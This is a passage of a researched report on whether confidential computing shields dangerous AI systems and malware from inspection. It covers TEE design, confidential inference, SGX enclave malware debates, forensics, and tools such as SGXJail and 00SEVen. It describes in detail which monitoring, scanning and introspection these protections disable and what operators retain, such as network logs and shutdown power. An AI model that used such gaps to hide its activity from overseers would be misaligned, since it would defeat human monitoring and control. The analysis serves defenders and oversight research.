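# Could confidential computing shield dangerous AI systems from inspection and defenders?

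## How confidential computing works and what it hides

Confidential computing lets a program run on someone else's machine without the machine's owner being able to read what the program is doing. Hospitals, banks and chatbot users have good reasons to want this. A company that cannot read its customers' conversations with an AI model cannot leak them, sell them or surrender them to a court. It also cannot notice that a customer is using the model to write malware, or that the model has started doing things nobody asked for. The protection blocks the operator (the company that runs the machines or the AI service) whether it is snooping or monitoring for harm. How much oversight the operator loses, and what could replace it, depends on the details of the technology.

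### Protected memory

Encryption has long protected data in storage and on the network. But a processor has to work on unencrypted data, and on an ordinary machine anyone with administrator rights can read that data in memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a standard industry reference, defines confidential computing as the protection of this "data in use" inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-protected area of a computer. The rest of the machine, including the owner's software, cannot read or alter what is inside it. The host is the machine and system software outside the TEE, which start it, feed it data and can switch it off.

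The Consortium requires a TEE to prevent unauthorised parties from viewing the data inside, changing the data or changing the code. Its list of parties that may count as unauthorised makes no exception for security staff and includes other programs, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several virtual ones), system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the hardware and anyone with physical access to it.

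The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how the processor reads data from memory, decrypts it with a key unique to that workload, computes on it in isolation, and encrypts the result before writing it back. The key stays in hardware, where even the most privileged software on the host cannot reach it.

TEEs come in two sizes. An enclave holds part of one program. Intel's SGX provides enclaves, and researchers have studied whether malware could hide in them. A confidential virtual machine is a whole rented virtual computer, including its operating system, running inside a TEE. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX provide these machines. Enclaves suited AI badly because programmers had to split their applications in two, memory-hungry programs ran slowly, and graphics chips had no support. A confidential virtual machine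 runs existing software unchanged and can use terabytes of memory, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting the step that turns text into units a language model can process.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the TEE's protection to hold. It can be as small as the chip and one short program for an enclave, but for a confidential virtual machine it includes an entire operating system and often, as ANSSI warns, start-up software that the cloud company supplies and the customer cannot inspect.

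Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA builds confidential computing into its Hopper and Blackwell chips and, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*, into the newer Vera Rubin platform. The GPU feature depends on a TEE on the main processor, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100 GPU. The two chips encrypt the traffic between them, and on Blackwell systems the GPUs that share a large model also encrypt their traffic with each other. Sources differ on whether data stays encrypted in the GPU's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says it does, whereas *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says it is unencrypted while the chip works on it, in which case isolation would have to protect it.

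The slowdown from confidential computing is no longer much of a barrier to using it. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. A well-configured system answering users' requests lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Poorly configured software lost 30 to 40%, and training lost 10 to 13%. They assumed the protection was secure and measured only its effect on performance. They also found that NVIDIA disables much of the tracing in its profiling tools, which engineers use to see what a GPU is doing, in confidential mode so that protected memory cannot leak through them. This is a small example of the inspection problem this report examines.

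### One request, step by step

The fullest public account of how the pieces fit together for AI is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by an AI security company, since renamed Irregular, and the maker of the Claude models. Confidential inference means running an AI model in a TEE so that the operator cannot read the prompts and answers, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), or both. Suppose a user wants to ask a chatbot about a medical test. In a design of the kind Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the request goes like this:

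1. The host loads a program into protected memory, and the hardware computes its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint that comes out different if anyone has altered the code. At this point the program is only a loader. It can fetch and run a model, but it contains neither the model nor any secret.
2. The hardware issues a remote attestation: a signed statement of which code the host loaded into the TEE. The statement carries a public key whose private half stays inside, and its signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Whoever asks for the statement can supply a random challenge for the hardware to sign along with the rest, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
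3. A key service, which holds the key to the encrypted weights, checks the attestation against a list of approved measurements. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key so that only this TEE can open it, and the loader decrypts the model inside.
4. The user's own software checks an attestation, and only then encrypts the prompt with the TEE's public key.
5. The host receives the encrypted prompt and passes it in. The program decrypts it, and the model computes on plain text with plain weights. (Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted exist, but they are too slow for large models.) If the GPU has its own TEE, the processor encrypts the data again for the trip there.
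6. The program encrypts the answer, and the host carries it back to the user.

The checks in steps 3 and 4 matter because the host does the loading. Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* explains that a customer who does not trust the operator has no reason to believe its claim that a TEE is running. Most users will not check signatures by hand, so software or a third party does it for them. The AI company Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, for example, assigns the job to an attestation service that Intel runs. A Stanford group that built a prototype of the whole exchange found no ready-made code for the job, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). Google Cloud now publishes tools for both ends of the connection.

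Who can read a prompt depends on where the user's encryption ends. A service can decrypt incoming messages itself before forwarding them to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not count such a system as protecting user data, even if it protects the model weights, because the provider has already seen the message.

### The user's secrets and the developer's

A system can aim to protect the user's data, the developer's model, or both, and each goal means shutting out different people.

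| What the TEE protects | Who cannot read it | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The cloud operator and the AI company | The user |
| The model's weights | The cloud operator, or the customer on whose machines the model runs | Usually the AI company that trained it |
| Both | Each party, as regards the others' secrets | Each party, as regards its own |

In the first case, the AI company can no longer see how people use its model. Apple, Meta and Google were all running services of this kind by late 2025, according to the forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. OpenAI has since built safety checks for its Private Inference service that run on data its staff cannot read.

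In the second case, the developer is worried about theft. The think tank RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, the top two of which are meant for models with dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for those two levels, where it is available. At those levels, a developer may want to seal the weights from the start of training so that its own staff never have direct access. The models with the strongest case for sealing are therefore also the ones outsiders have most reason to inspect. RAND's conditions partly address this by requiring someone to specify, audit and sign the code in the TEE beforehand. However, the audit is meant to ensure that the code does not leak the weights, not to find out what the model will do.

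The third case changes who can police misuse. In a reference design from NVIDIA, a developer ships its encrypted model to a customer's data centre. The customer cannot copy the model, and the developer does not see the prompts or the answers. A developer that serves its model over the internet can look for abuse in the traffic, but in this design only the customer can, which is of little use if the customer is misusing the model.

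### What the host still sees and controls

When Irregular announced the joint paper, it described inference inside a TEE as "completely invisible to the outside world". This is true of the contents, but the operator still knows that the workload exists, which account pays for it, when it started and how much processor time, memory and bandwidth it uses. The workload's network traffic passes through equipment the operator runs, so the operator can record how much data goes out, when and to which address, even if it cannot read the data. If a confidential virtual machine attacks other computers, its packets must take the same route, where ordinary network monitoring can catch them.

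Some services deliberately reduce even this. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes a relay, run by a separate company, that strips the user's internet address from each request. As long as the relay and the service do not collude, the service cannot tie a request to a person, which makes it harder for an abuse team to spot one account that keeps coming back.

A TEE does not stop the host from shutting down the workload inside it. Computer security traditionally has three goals, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) sets out for several kinds of trusted computer: confidentiality (nobody reads what they should not), integrity (nobody tampers) and availability (the system keeps running). A TEE offers the first two. The Consortium's analysis places attacks on availability outside what current TEEs address, and Bertani's *Confidential Computing*,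 which compares the technologies of Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM, finds that all four exclude such attacks when the target is the protected virtual machine. A TEE could hardly guarantee availability, since the host supplies the electricity. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, write that the host creates, pauses and destroys the virtual machine and can deny it processor time, memory or network access at any time. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise says that the operator can power the machine off, block its network or refuse to launch it.

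Confidential computing does not by itself remove the operator's power to stop a program. That power is a gap in the protection for a customer, but it is the most important control left for anyone worried about a dangerous program. However, an operator who cannot look inside has to decide on outside evidence whether to stop a paying customer's work, and stopping it wipes the working memory that might have shown what the program was doing. The power also belongs to whoever runs the machine, who may not be the person with reason to use it.

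The key service in step 3 gives the developer finer control. A TEE that has lost its keys on shutdown needs the service's approval to decrypt the model again, so whoever runs the service can withdraw approval for one version of the code and keep that version from starting anywhere new. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the service to decrypt weights. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when the system needs a key. These measures are meant to prevent theft, but an investigator could also use the log to see when and where copies of the model had started. The service cannot stop a copy that is already running with its key in memory, so somebody has to stop the machine.

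The secrecy is imperfect because timing, power use and similar side effects can reveal some of what a TEE is doing, and manufacturers exclude many such leaks from their guarantees. ANSSI concluded in October 2025 that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. These weaknesses should worry users, but they don't help defenders much. Defenders can't rely on a flaw that a determined attacker might exploit as a way to monitor systems, and manufacturers try to fix such flaws as they are discovered.

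### What attestation proves

An attestation shows which code the host loaded and on what hardware, but not whether that code is safe. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, a 2023 paper by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft, notes that a sufficiently suspicious user could in principle download all the source code behind a service, review it, rebuild it and compare fingerprints. The paper argues that this is too much to expect of users in practice, because experts still find critical flaws in code that has been in use for years, and cloud services often change every week.

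Their alternative is a public ledger where parties can add entries but nobody can remove them. Before a service runs new code, its provider signs a claim endorsing the code's fingerprint and registers the claim. The ledger combines its entries into a tree of fingerprints with a single signed root, so changing any old entry would change the root. The provider gets a receipt containing the root and the few intermediate fingerprints needed to recompute it, which a user's software can check quickly on its own. If an authority then forced the provider to send one user to a doctored copy of the service, the copy would have to appear in the ledger, where an auditor could find it and prove who had signed for it. The scheme deters bad code and helps assign blame for it, but it does not stop anyone from registering it, and it depends on somebody doing the audits.

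AI adds a difficulty. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the loader be generic, so that the same program can run many models. A measurement of the loader alone then does not settle which model is running. A designer can add a fingerprint of the weights, but this identifies a file of several hundred billion numbers, and nobody can read off from those numbers how the model will behave. An attested model might help with a cyberattack as readily as with homework. (Attestation can also fail at its own narrow task, through stolen keys or unmeasured code, which bears mainly on outside audits.)

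NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists three kinds of mistrust in a shared data centre. Developers fear that the operator will steal their models, users fear that someone will read their data, and operators cannot assume that a tenant's workload is benign. Encrypted memory addresses the first two concerns but makes the third worse, because the tools NVIDIA lists as blocked, including memory inspection and administrators' debugging tools, are the ones an operator would use to check whether a workload is benign.

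### Who loses sight of what

At least five kinds of people or tools can end up on the wrong side of the barrier, and they lose different things:

- Security software on the host, which normally scans memory for malicious code.
- The cloud operator, which has to deal with customers who attack others from its machines.
- The AI company, which looks for misuse in prompts and answers and for misbehaviour in its own models.
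- The auditor, who wants to test a model or confirm that a company runs the one it promised.
- The incident responder, who arrives after a break-in and needs evidence. A standard method here is introspection, meaning examination of a running machine's memory from outside it.

Different parties can hold these roles. A bank that runs its own model in a confidential virtual machine shuts out the cloud operator, but its own security team can still install monitoring inside. An AI company that gives up access to its users' prompts shuts itself out. Because it matters from whom a system is hidden, each of the eight cases that follow raises the same four questions: who can no longer look inside, what they can still see from outside, who can stop the system and whether they would have grounds to, and which defences work without opening the TEE to everyone.

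## Malware in Intel SGX enclaves

Security researchers noticed early on that an SGX enclave could hide a malicious program as effectively as it hides an encryption key or a copyrighted film. On a personal computer, neither the owner nor the owner's antivirus software would be able to inspect the program.

### The debate from 2013 to 2019

*SGXJail* (Weiser, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) traces the debate over enclave malware to a blog post that the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska wrote in 2013, when Intel had announced SGX but not yet released it. Antivirus software mostly examines files before they run and watches programs in memory while they run. SGX blocks the second method. It also weakens the first, because an enclave can receive encrypted code after it has started. Companies can use this legitimately to protect proprietary software from copying, but it also makes a clean file on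 disk weak evidence that an enclave is harmless.

Researchers considered several remedies, and Weiser and colleagues explain why none was widely adopted. Intel could have let certified antivirus products look inside enclaves, but that would have defeated the purpose of SGX. Security software could watch the data going in and out, but it would raise false alarms and miss real attacks. Every enclave that loads code at run time could be required to carry its own malware scanner, but someone would have to choose the scanner, keep it up to date and make sure it didn't leak the enclave's secrets. *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) adds that a built-in scanner enlarges the trusted computing base.

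The abstract of *The Wolf In SGX Clothing*, a 2018 conference talk by the malware analyst Marion Marschalek, described SGX as "a blind spot by definition" for threat hunters. According to the abstract, nobody had yet given a realistic account of what an enclave could and could not hide.

A year later, Michael Schwarz, Samuel Weiser and Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology published the best-known demonstration, *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX* (2019). They showed that a malicious enclave could secretly impersonate the ordinary program that contained it.

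### Intel's reply

In SC Media's *PoC hides malware in Intel SGX enclave*, an Intel spokesperson responded that the research relied on assumptions "outside the threat model for Intel SGX". The spokesperson said that SGX protects the code in an enclave but does not guarantee that the code comes from a trusted source, and that Intel recommends using software from trusted sources.

The statement is correct as a defence of the product, since the Graz team had not broken into anyone's enclave. But the researchers worried that SGX would protect malicious code as well as it protects any other code, and the statement mostly restates that problem. Intel's threat model is designed to protect the enclave's developer and treats everything outside the enclave as potentially hostile. It does not account for a computer owner who suspects the enclave.

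The advice about trusted sources is sensible, but even a trustworthy developer can ship a dangerous enclave. Symantec's *Dispelling Myths Around SGX Malware*, which the antivirus company published in response to the Graz work, points out that attackers can infect a legitimate developer's machine and slip their code into a trusted product, as happened with the clean-up tool CCleaner. An honest developer can also ship an enclave with a bug that lets an attacker take it over. In ordinary software, a defender who trusted the wrong supplier can still find the malicious code in memory, but an enclave prevents that second check.

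### Dependence on an ordinary program

The sceptics correctly note that an SGX enclave cannot open a file or send anything over the network by itself. It needs a host program, the ordinary application that loads the enclave and passes data in and out, and defenders can inspect that program like any other. Symantec built its own Windows version of the Graz demonstration and reported that its existing products stopped the attack when the enclave tried to act through its host program. Symantec was selling those products and tested them against an attack it already knew, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

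Küçük, Moyle and colleagues (2022) go much further in *SoK*, a paper led by researchers at Oxford. They examine twelve claims about enclave malware, call them all myths, and conclude that an enclave makes malware less effective in every respect they consider. Code in an enclave has only an ordinary user's privileges and cannot restart itself after a reboot. The host operating system can watch the enclave's behaviour from outside, including its file operations, and can kill it. An attacker who relies on SGX also gives up most potential victims, because by 2022 Intel had dropped the feature from consumer devices and kept it only in servers.

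The paper also criticises how researchers had demonstrated the threat. A flaw in SGX itself could affect a great many machines, though Intel could fix it with an update. Some demonstrations instead used an enclave the researchers had written for the purpose, "not adhering to base assumptions of SGX". One of those assumptions is that developers keep malicious code out of their enclaves. Küçük and colleagues object that such demonstrations tend to skip the hard parts of a real attack. One ransomware study, for instance, began with the malware already installed on a machine without antivirus software.

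This is a good argument about how likely enclave malware is, at least from criminals who want to infect as many computers as possible. It is less persuasive as a reason for defenders not to worry, because attackers don't have to follow a manufacturer's assumptions. The paper also leaves out targeted attacks by skilled groups, who might find good concealment worth the extra work. It assumes that defenders use modern tools that monitor behaviour, and it compares the two kinds of malware by reasoning rather than experiment. Even if an enclave's behaviour exposes it, someone still has to find out what the code did and what it took.

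### What investigators can recover

*The evidence beyond the wall* (Toffalini, Oliveri and colleagues, 2021) examines what an analyst with a copy of a computer's memory can learn about what its enclaves were doing. The team, from EURECOM, the Singapore University of Technology and Design and Cisco, collected 45 enclaves: 40 samples from software development kits, three from a commercial product called Conclave, and two pieces of enclave malware that researchers had written as demonstrations. They ran each test on both a physical machine and a rented virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

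Ordinary forensic tools miss enclaves because they copy only the memory regions that the operating system lists, and enclave memory is not among them. The team therefore wrote a tool that gets the locations of the protected regions from the processor. The rest of the method works because an enclave cannot manage its own memory. The operating system has to assign memory pages to it and keep records of them, and those records show which program contains an enclave, where it is and how its developer configured it. With one of Intel's two Linux drivers, the records also include enclaves that their programs no longer use but the system has not yet cleared.

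The analyst can then examine the host program. The permissions on an enclave's memory pages show its rough layout, including how much code it holds. Development kits also generate standard tables of the functions that the host program and the enclave use to call each other. An analyst who finds these tables can tell, for example, that an enclave can write files or use the network.

The results depended heavily on whether an enclave ran in debug mode or release mode. Outside software can read an enclave's memory only in debug mode, which developers use for testing.

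| What an analyst wants to know | Debug mode | Release mode |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is an enclave, and in which program | Yes | Yes |
| How much code it holds | Yes | Yes |
| Which functions connect it to its host program | Yes, automatically if the development kit is known | The same |
| The code, data and keys inside | Yes, with a tool that supports SGX | No, unless the processor has a known, unpatched flaw |

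Within those limits, the tools found every enclave and correctly identified the connecting functions in all 45 samples, although for Conclave an analyst first had to point the tool at the right file. An analysis took about four minutes on average and half an hour at worst. When the team pretended not to know which driver the system used, the tools still found all the enclaves but also wrongly flagged three other programs. A careful malware author might build an enclave with an unknown development kit. In that case the tools could find only the entry point, and an analyst would have to work out the rest by hand.

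In both malware cases, the decisive evidence was in the host program's ordinary memory, where the enclave had left traces of its interference. The first sample was fairly easy to spot because the machine contained an unexpected enclave. The second had taken over a database's legitimate enclave. The list of enclaves looked normal and the database worked properly, so in the team's scenario the investigation began only because the owner had noticed strange outgoing network traffic. Three of the five researchers had also helped write the second sample, so they knew what to look for, which an investigator in a real case would not.

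Another, more important limitation is that the team ran its test enclaves in debug mode and simulated release mode by ignoring the contents. This is reasonable because the records outside the enclave are the same in both modes, but it also shows how little evidence investigators have when the contents really are sealed. Toffalini and colleagues cite earlier research in which an analyst with complete access to a machine still could not recover an encryption key from an enclave. Such a key is the only evidence that would let a ransomware victim recover their files.

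### SGXJail

Weiser and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the Graz demonstration or related attack research, tried to limit the damage in advance, rather than investigate it afterward as forensics does, and to do so without looking inside the enclave. They traced the problem to an asymmetry in SGX. The host program cannot access the enclave's memory, but the enclave can read and change all of the host program's memory and, when it hands back control, choose where the host program resumes.

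SGXJail removes those privileges by moving the enclave into a separate process with its own memory. The enclave can still tamper with anything in that process, but the user's application is no longer there. The two sides communicate through a small area of shared memory. SGXJail copies the application's requests into this area, and a dispatcher on the other side delivers them to the enclave. The enclave's answers, and its own requests for services, come back the same way. SGXJail permits only the requests listed in an interface file that developers already have to supply with each enclave.

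A filter in the operating system provides a second barrier. If the enclave takes over the process that confines it, it can make only two kinds of system call, one to synchronize messages and one to shut the process down. Only the application has to be rebuilt, since the enclave needs no changes and keeps its original signature.

The team measured the prototype's slowdown on an ordinary laptop. Each call between application and enclave took just under three microseconds longer. An enclave that made no outgoing calls did not slow down. At 10,000 outgoing calls per second of enclave computation the slowdown was below 3%, at 50,000 it was about 11%, and at 100,000 it was still under 20%. Saving small encrypted files, which requires many calls back and forth, was about 20% slower in the worst case. These slowdowns are modest for most software, but the prototype did not yet support enclaves that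 run several threads at once.

SGXJail does not detect malware, and it cannot stop a malicious enclave from misusing functions the application offers it, such as one that opens any file on the computer. It also does not stop an enclave from wasting processor time, for instance by mining cryptocurrency. Most importantly, it protects an honest application from a malicious enclave that somebody else supplied, such as a browser plug-in. An attacker who writes both the application and the enclave will not choose to install it. The team suggests that administrators could enforce SGXJail across a whole machine by replacing Intel's standard software libraries, but did not build that version.

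They also designed a hardware variant in which the processor would block the enclave from accessing the host application's memory and force it to exit at a fixed point. They expected this to add almost no overhead, and urged Intel to distribute the changes as an update. Two years later, *Stockade* (2021), another hardware proposal, still listed the enclave's unrestricted access to its host application's memory among SGX's limitations.

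### Who may sign an enclave

Signing rules could in principle ensure that enclaves come from a trusted source, as Intel's reply called for. Developers originally needed Intel's approval to run an enclave in release mode. But according to the Graz researchers, whom Symantec quotes, Intel approved the developer's signing key and did not inspect the enclaves later signed with it. They added that a student had found the process easy to get through. Later versions of SGX have a feature called flexible launch control that can remove Intel from the decision.

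Even a weak requirement for Intel's approval may have some value. Toffalini and colleagues argue that malware authors don't want to identify themselves to Intel, which gives them a reason to stay in debug mode, where an investigator with the right tool can read everything in the enclave. This deterrent works only where enclaves still need Intel's approval to run outside debug mode.

On personal computers, Microsoft's rules are now the more relevant ones. Windows has its own enclaves, called VBS enclaves after the virtualization-based security that isolates them. Microsoft describes them as a software-based TEE. They don't need SGX because Windows' virtualisation layer keeps the rest of the system out. As with SGX, memory access is one-way. Microsoft tells developers that an enclave can access its host program's memory, but the host can't access the enclave's.

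Microsoft controls what can run in an enclave more tightly than Intel did. According to its *Development guide for Virtualization-based security (VBS) Enclaves*, Windows checks an enclave's signature when a program loads it and refuses to load an unsigned one. For software that developers release to the public, the signature must come through Microsoft's Trusted Signing service and includes information that identifies the author. Microsoft's *Securely design your applications and protect your sensitive data with VBS enclaves*, a 2024 post, extends the requirement to any code library the enclave loads. Microsoft's *Trusted Signing resources and roles* puts the enclave certificate in the group that requires public identity validation, which is stricter than the group for companies' internal software. In the development guide, Microsoft also tells developers never to release an enclave with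 debugging switched on.

Microsoft changed the rules for VBS enclaves again in 2025. Existing enclaves still work on older versions of Windows 11, but once their developers change and re-sign them, they run only on version 24H2 or later, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice in *VBS enclaves deprecated on Windows 11 23H2 and earlier*.

All this makes it much harder to run an anonymous enclave on an up-to-date Windows computer. But a signature, like an attestation, does not show that the code is safe. The security company Akamai also notes that although only approved developers can sign an enclave, any program on the computer can load one that somebody else has signed. In 2025 Akamai showed that attackers could in principle misuse Windows enclaves to evade common security tools.

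### Real attacks

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of criminals or spies using enclave malware against a real victim. Akamai itself called the attacks on Windows enclaves largely theoretical in 2025, but expected capable criminals to look into them. The Graz researchers made a similar prediction about SGX in 2019.

The lack of cases is some evidence for the sceptics. Ordinary malware already evades detection often enough that few attackers need an enclave, and only a limited number of machines support one. The lack of cases would be stronger evidence if investigators routinely looked for malware in enclaves. An investigator with tools like those of Toffalini and colleagues would probably notice an enclave that did not belong, but an investigator with only standard tools could miss it.

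Defenders currently benefit because few programs use enclaves. Akamai recommends that security teams list the legitimate uses on their systems, then watch for unfamiliar programs that load the enclave libraries or call the Windows functions that create enclaves. A team that finds one can stop the program before asking its author about it. This approach gets harder as more everyday software adopts enclaves, because an unfamiliar one will be less suspicious.

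## Investigating confidential virtual machines in the cloud

An investigator who finds a suspicious SGX enclave can examine the ordinary program around it, where Toffalini and colleagues found their decisive evidence. A confidential virtual machine has no such program, because the operating system, its list of running programs and all the customer's software are inside the protected memory. The cloud operator has to rely on network traffic, resource use and whatever logs the machine sends out.

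Cloud operators investigate rented machines mainly because an intruder may have broken into an honest customer's machine or because the customer may be causing harm. Researchers have found ways to restore much of the inspection that confidential computing blocks, but these help only in the first case, where an honest customer wants to cooperate.

### How scanners inspect an ordinary machine

The hypervisor can read everything in an ordinary rented machine's memory, which lets Google build a scanner called Virtual Machine Threat Detection into its hypervisor. The scanner looks for cryptocurrency miners and for rootkits, which are malware that takes control of the kernel (the core of the operating system) and hides its activity. According to Google Cloud, it scans each machine's memory right after the machine is created and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing the machine.

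The scanner looks for rootkits by comparing the kernel's code and fixed data with fingerprints of what they should contain, and by checking that important kernel tables still point to legitimate code. It looks for miners by comparing memory contents and processor activity with known patterns. At least once a day, it also copies the machine's disk and searches the copy for known malware. The customer doesn't have to install anything, and an intruder who controls the operating system can't simply switch the scanner off.

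Some evidence can be collected without reading a machine's memory. Google Cloud runs a separate set of detections based on logs. Schwarz and Rossow note in *00SEVen* (2024) that operators can also watch a machine's traffic for suspicious connections, such as those to servers known to control malware, and warn the customer.

### What the operator loses

Google's scanner does not support confidential virtual machines because, according to Google Cloud, they encrypt their memory. The exclusion also covers disk scanning, although memory encryption would not by itself prevent a scan of the disk. Separately, the service can't scan disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, which announced the scanner's public preview, listed the exclusion of confidential machines among the company's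 steps to safeguard customers' trust. The policy promises customers privacy, but it also prevents the scanner from detecting threats on those machines.

The scanner mainly serves customers. Its findings go to the organisation that rents the machine, through Google's security console, and that organisation can turn the scanner off. Honest customers who move to a confidential machine therefore lose a protection against intruders, but dishonest ones could already disable the scanner.

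The obstacle extends beyond Google. Schwarz and Rossow explain that AMD's SEV-SNP blocks every attempt to inspect a virtual machine's memory or processor registers from outside. Customers can still run forensic tools inside the machine, but a rootkit that controls the operating system can tamper with the tools and their results.

GPUs also report less in confidential mode. Servers normally have a small management controller through which technicians can read a GPU's temperature, inventory and performance counters, even when the main system is down. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that in confidential mode the GPU sends only anonymous data about its health through this channel. It also disables the performance counters, because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing. A development mode keeps the encryption but turns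 the counters back on, so engineers can study a workload before deployment. This doesn't help investigators examine a live machine whose owner chose the standard confidential mode.

Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode also restricts profiling tools, and an operations guide from NVIDIA (2025) lists Nsight Systems among the tools the mode blocks. The guide also tells operators not to install the GPU's driver on the host, for the practical reason that a host controlling the GPU can't pass it through to the customer's machine.

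| Evidence | Ordinary machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, read from the hypervisor | Available | Unreadable |
| Copy of the disk | Readable if the operator has the key | The same, but Google's scanner skips these machines |
| Security software inside the machine | Only if the customer installs it | The same |
| Network addresses, times and volumes | Available | Available |
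| Use of processor time, memory and storage | Available | Available |
| GPU performance counters | Available | Disabled in normal confidential mode |

### NVIDIA's division of duties

NVIDIA's reference design for running a developer's encrypted model in a customer's data centre makes the platform operator responsible for the host, networking, storage, monitoring and incident response. The operator must do this without access to unencrypted model weights, model keys or decrypted memory.

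NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists the information the operator gets instead. The host reports its use of processor, memory, storage and network, along with the GPU's health and mode. The protected machine reports its throughput, response times, GPU utilisation and application errors, but no prompts or answers. A separate log records each attestation and each decision to release a key, including the machine's identity, the image version, the time and the reason for any failure. The stated aim is "enough signal to debug availability, not enough to reconstruct confidential payloads". This is sensible for keeping a service running, but investigating an intrusion often requires more information.

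Suppose the firewall shows that a confidential machine has started sending out far more data than usual. The responder can check the destination against the approved list and use the attestation log to confirm that the machine started with an approved image. A mismatch would be a strong lead, but a match would show only that the machine was running the right code when it started, since an intruder could have arrived later. The responder can also compare the traffic with the number of requests the service reports. But the model's developer decides which events the software reports, and those reports may be unreliable after a break-in because they come from the machine under suspicion.

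The responder can then block the network, switch the machine off or replace it. NVIDIA's emergency procedure for replacing a machine does not give the operator unencrypted keys or a way to log in past the developer's restrictions. If the responder adds a forensic tool to the replacement and the tool changes a component that the attestation covers, the key service will not release the model's keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. Even with the tool installed, the replacement starts with fresh memory that holds no trace of what happened in the old machine.

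The rest of the evidence is spread among other parties. The developer knows what it put in the image, but NVIDIA's table lists it as not trusted with access to the customer's infrastructure or operational logs. The operator has the host's logs but can't see inside the image. NVIDIA suggests that the parties agree in advance on signed software, permitted network paths, logging rules, attestation evidence and a policy for releasing keys. The list doesn't cover examining a suspect machine's memory, which would be worth settling before an incident. A responder would most want to look inside the machine if the developer's image were malicious or the software inside were vulnerable, and NVIDIA states that the design does not protect against either.

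### 00SEVen

Schwarz and Rossow, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, restored introspection for one of the parties, the virtual machine's owner (the customer who rents it). Their system, 00SEVen, uses a feature of AMD's SEV-SNP that divides a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels. Software at the top level can read all of the machine's memory and restrict what the lower levels can access. Normally the operating system starts at the top level and the other three stay empty. 00SEVen puts a small inspection agent at the top level and moves the operating system down one.

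An intruder who takes over the operating system still can't alter the agent. Neither can the cloud operator, because the agent is inside the encrypted machine. An inspection works as follows:

1. The owner's analysis program connects to the agent through a relay on the host. The agent accepts only a client with the owner's certificate. The owner's program checks an attestation that the agent is genuine and running at the top level, and the two encrypt everything they send each other.
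2. The owner asks for a pause. The agent has the hypervisor stop the operating system, then changes a setting in its saved registers so that the processor will refuse to run it. The hypervisor cannot restart it until the agent changes the setting back.
3. The owner requests specific pieces of memory, such as the kernel's list of running processes. This avoids downloading many gigabytes.
4. The owner either lets the machine continue or keeps it paused for a closer look.

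The owner can also have the agent guard particular areas of memory. If anything tries to change them, the agent pauses the machine and alerts the owner, so an analyst can catch a rootkit as it installs.

The researchers ran ten standard checks on an AMD server. With the analysis program on another server in the same local network, 00SEVen's median times ranged from 69 to 204 milliseconds. A conventional introspection tool, running on the same host as an unprotected machine, took 68 to 151 milliseconds. 00SEVen was 20% slower on average, mostly because of the network. It adds no slowdown when nobody is inspecting the machine. Its software reserves 256 MiB of memory by default, although it needs only about 10 MiB.

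Guarding memory is much slower. The conventional tool handled one blocked write in 13 microseconds, while 00SEVen with a remote owner took between about one and 45 milliseconds. Schwarz and Rossow therefore recommend memory guarding mainly for critical areas that programs rarely change.

The prototype detected all four open-source rootkits tested, each in less than 0.3 seconds. The researchers had written checks for these rootkits, so the result is better evidence that the agent gives reliable access to memory than that it would expose unfamiliar malware. A more practical test started from a suspicious network address, which a cloud operator might pass on to a customer. 00SEVen identified the process behind the connection in about an eighth of a second. The operator can therefore help the customer find the cause of suspicious traffic without seeing anything confidential.

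The agent has to be there from the start, because it sets up its protection while the machine boots. If an owner discovers a break-in on a machine without the agent, they can only add it by restarting, which erases the memory they wanted to examine. The cloud company also has to support 00SEVen, because it needs changes to the hypervisor for scheduling the agent, carrying its messages and pausing the machine.

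That dependence also lets a hostile cloud operator interfere to some extent. Schwarz and Rossow assume that the operator and the intruder are not working together. If they were, the operator could delay an inspection and warn the intruder to remove any traces first, although long or frequent delays might expose them.

### Successors and gaps

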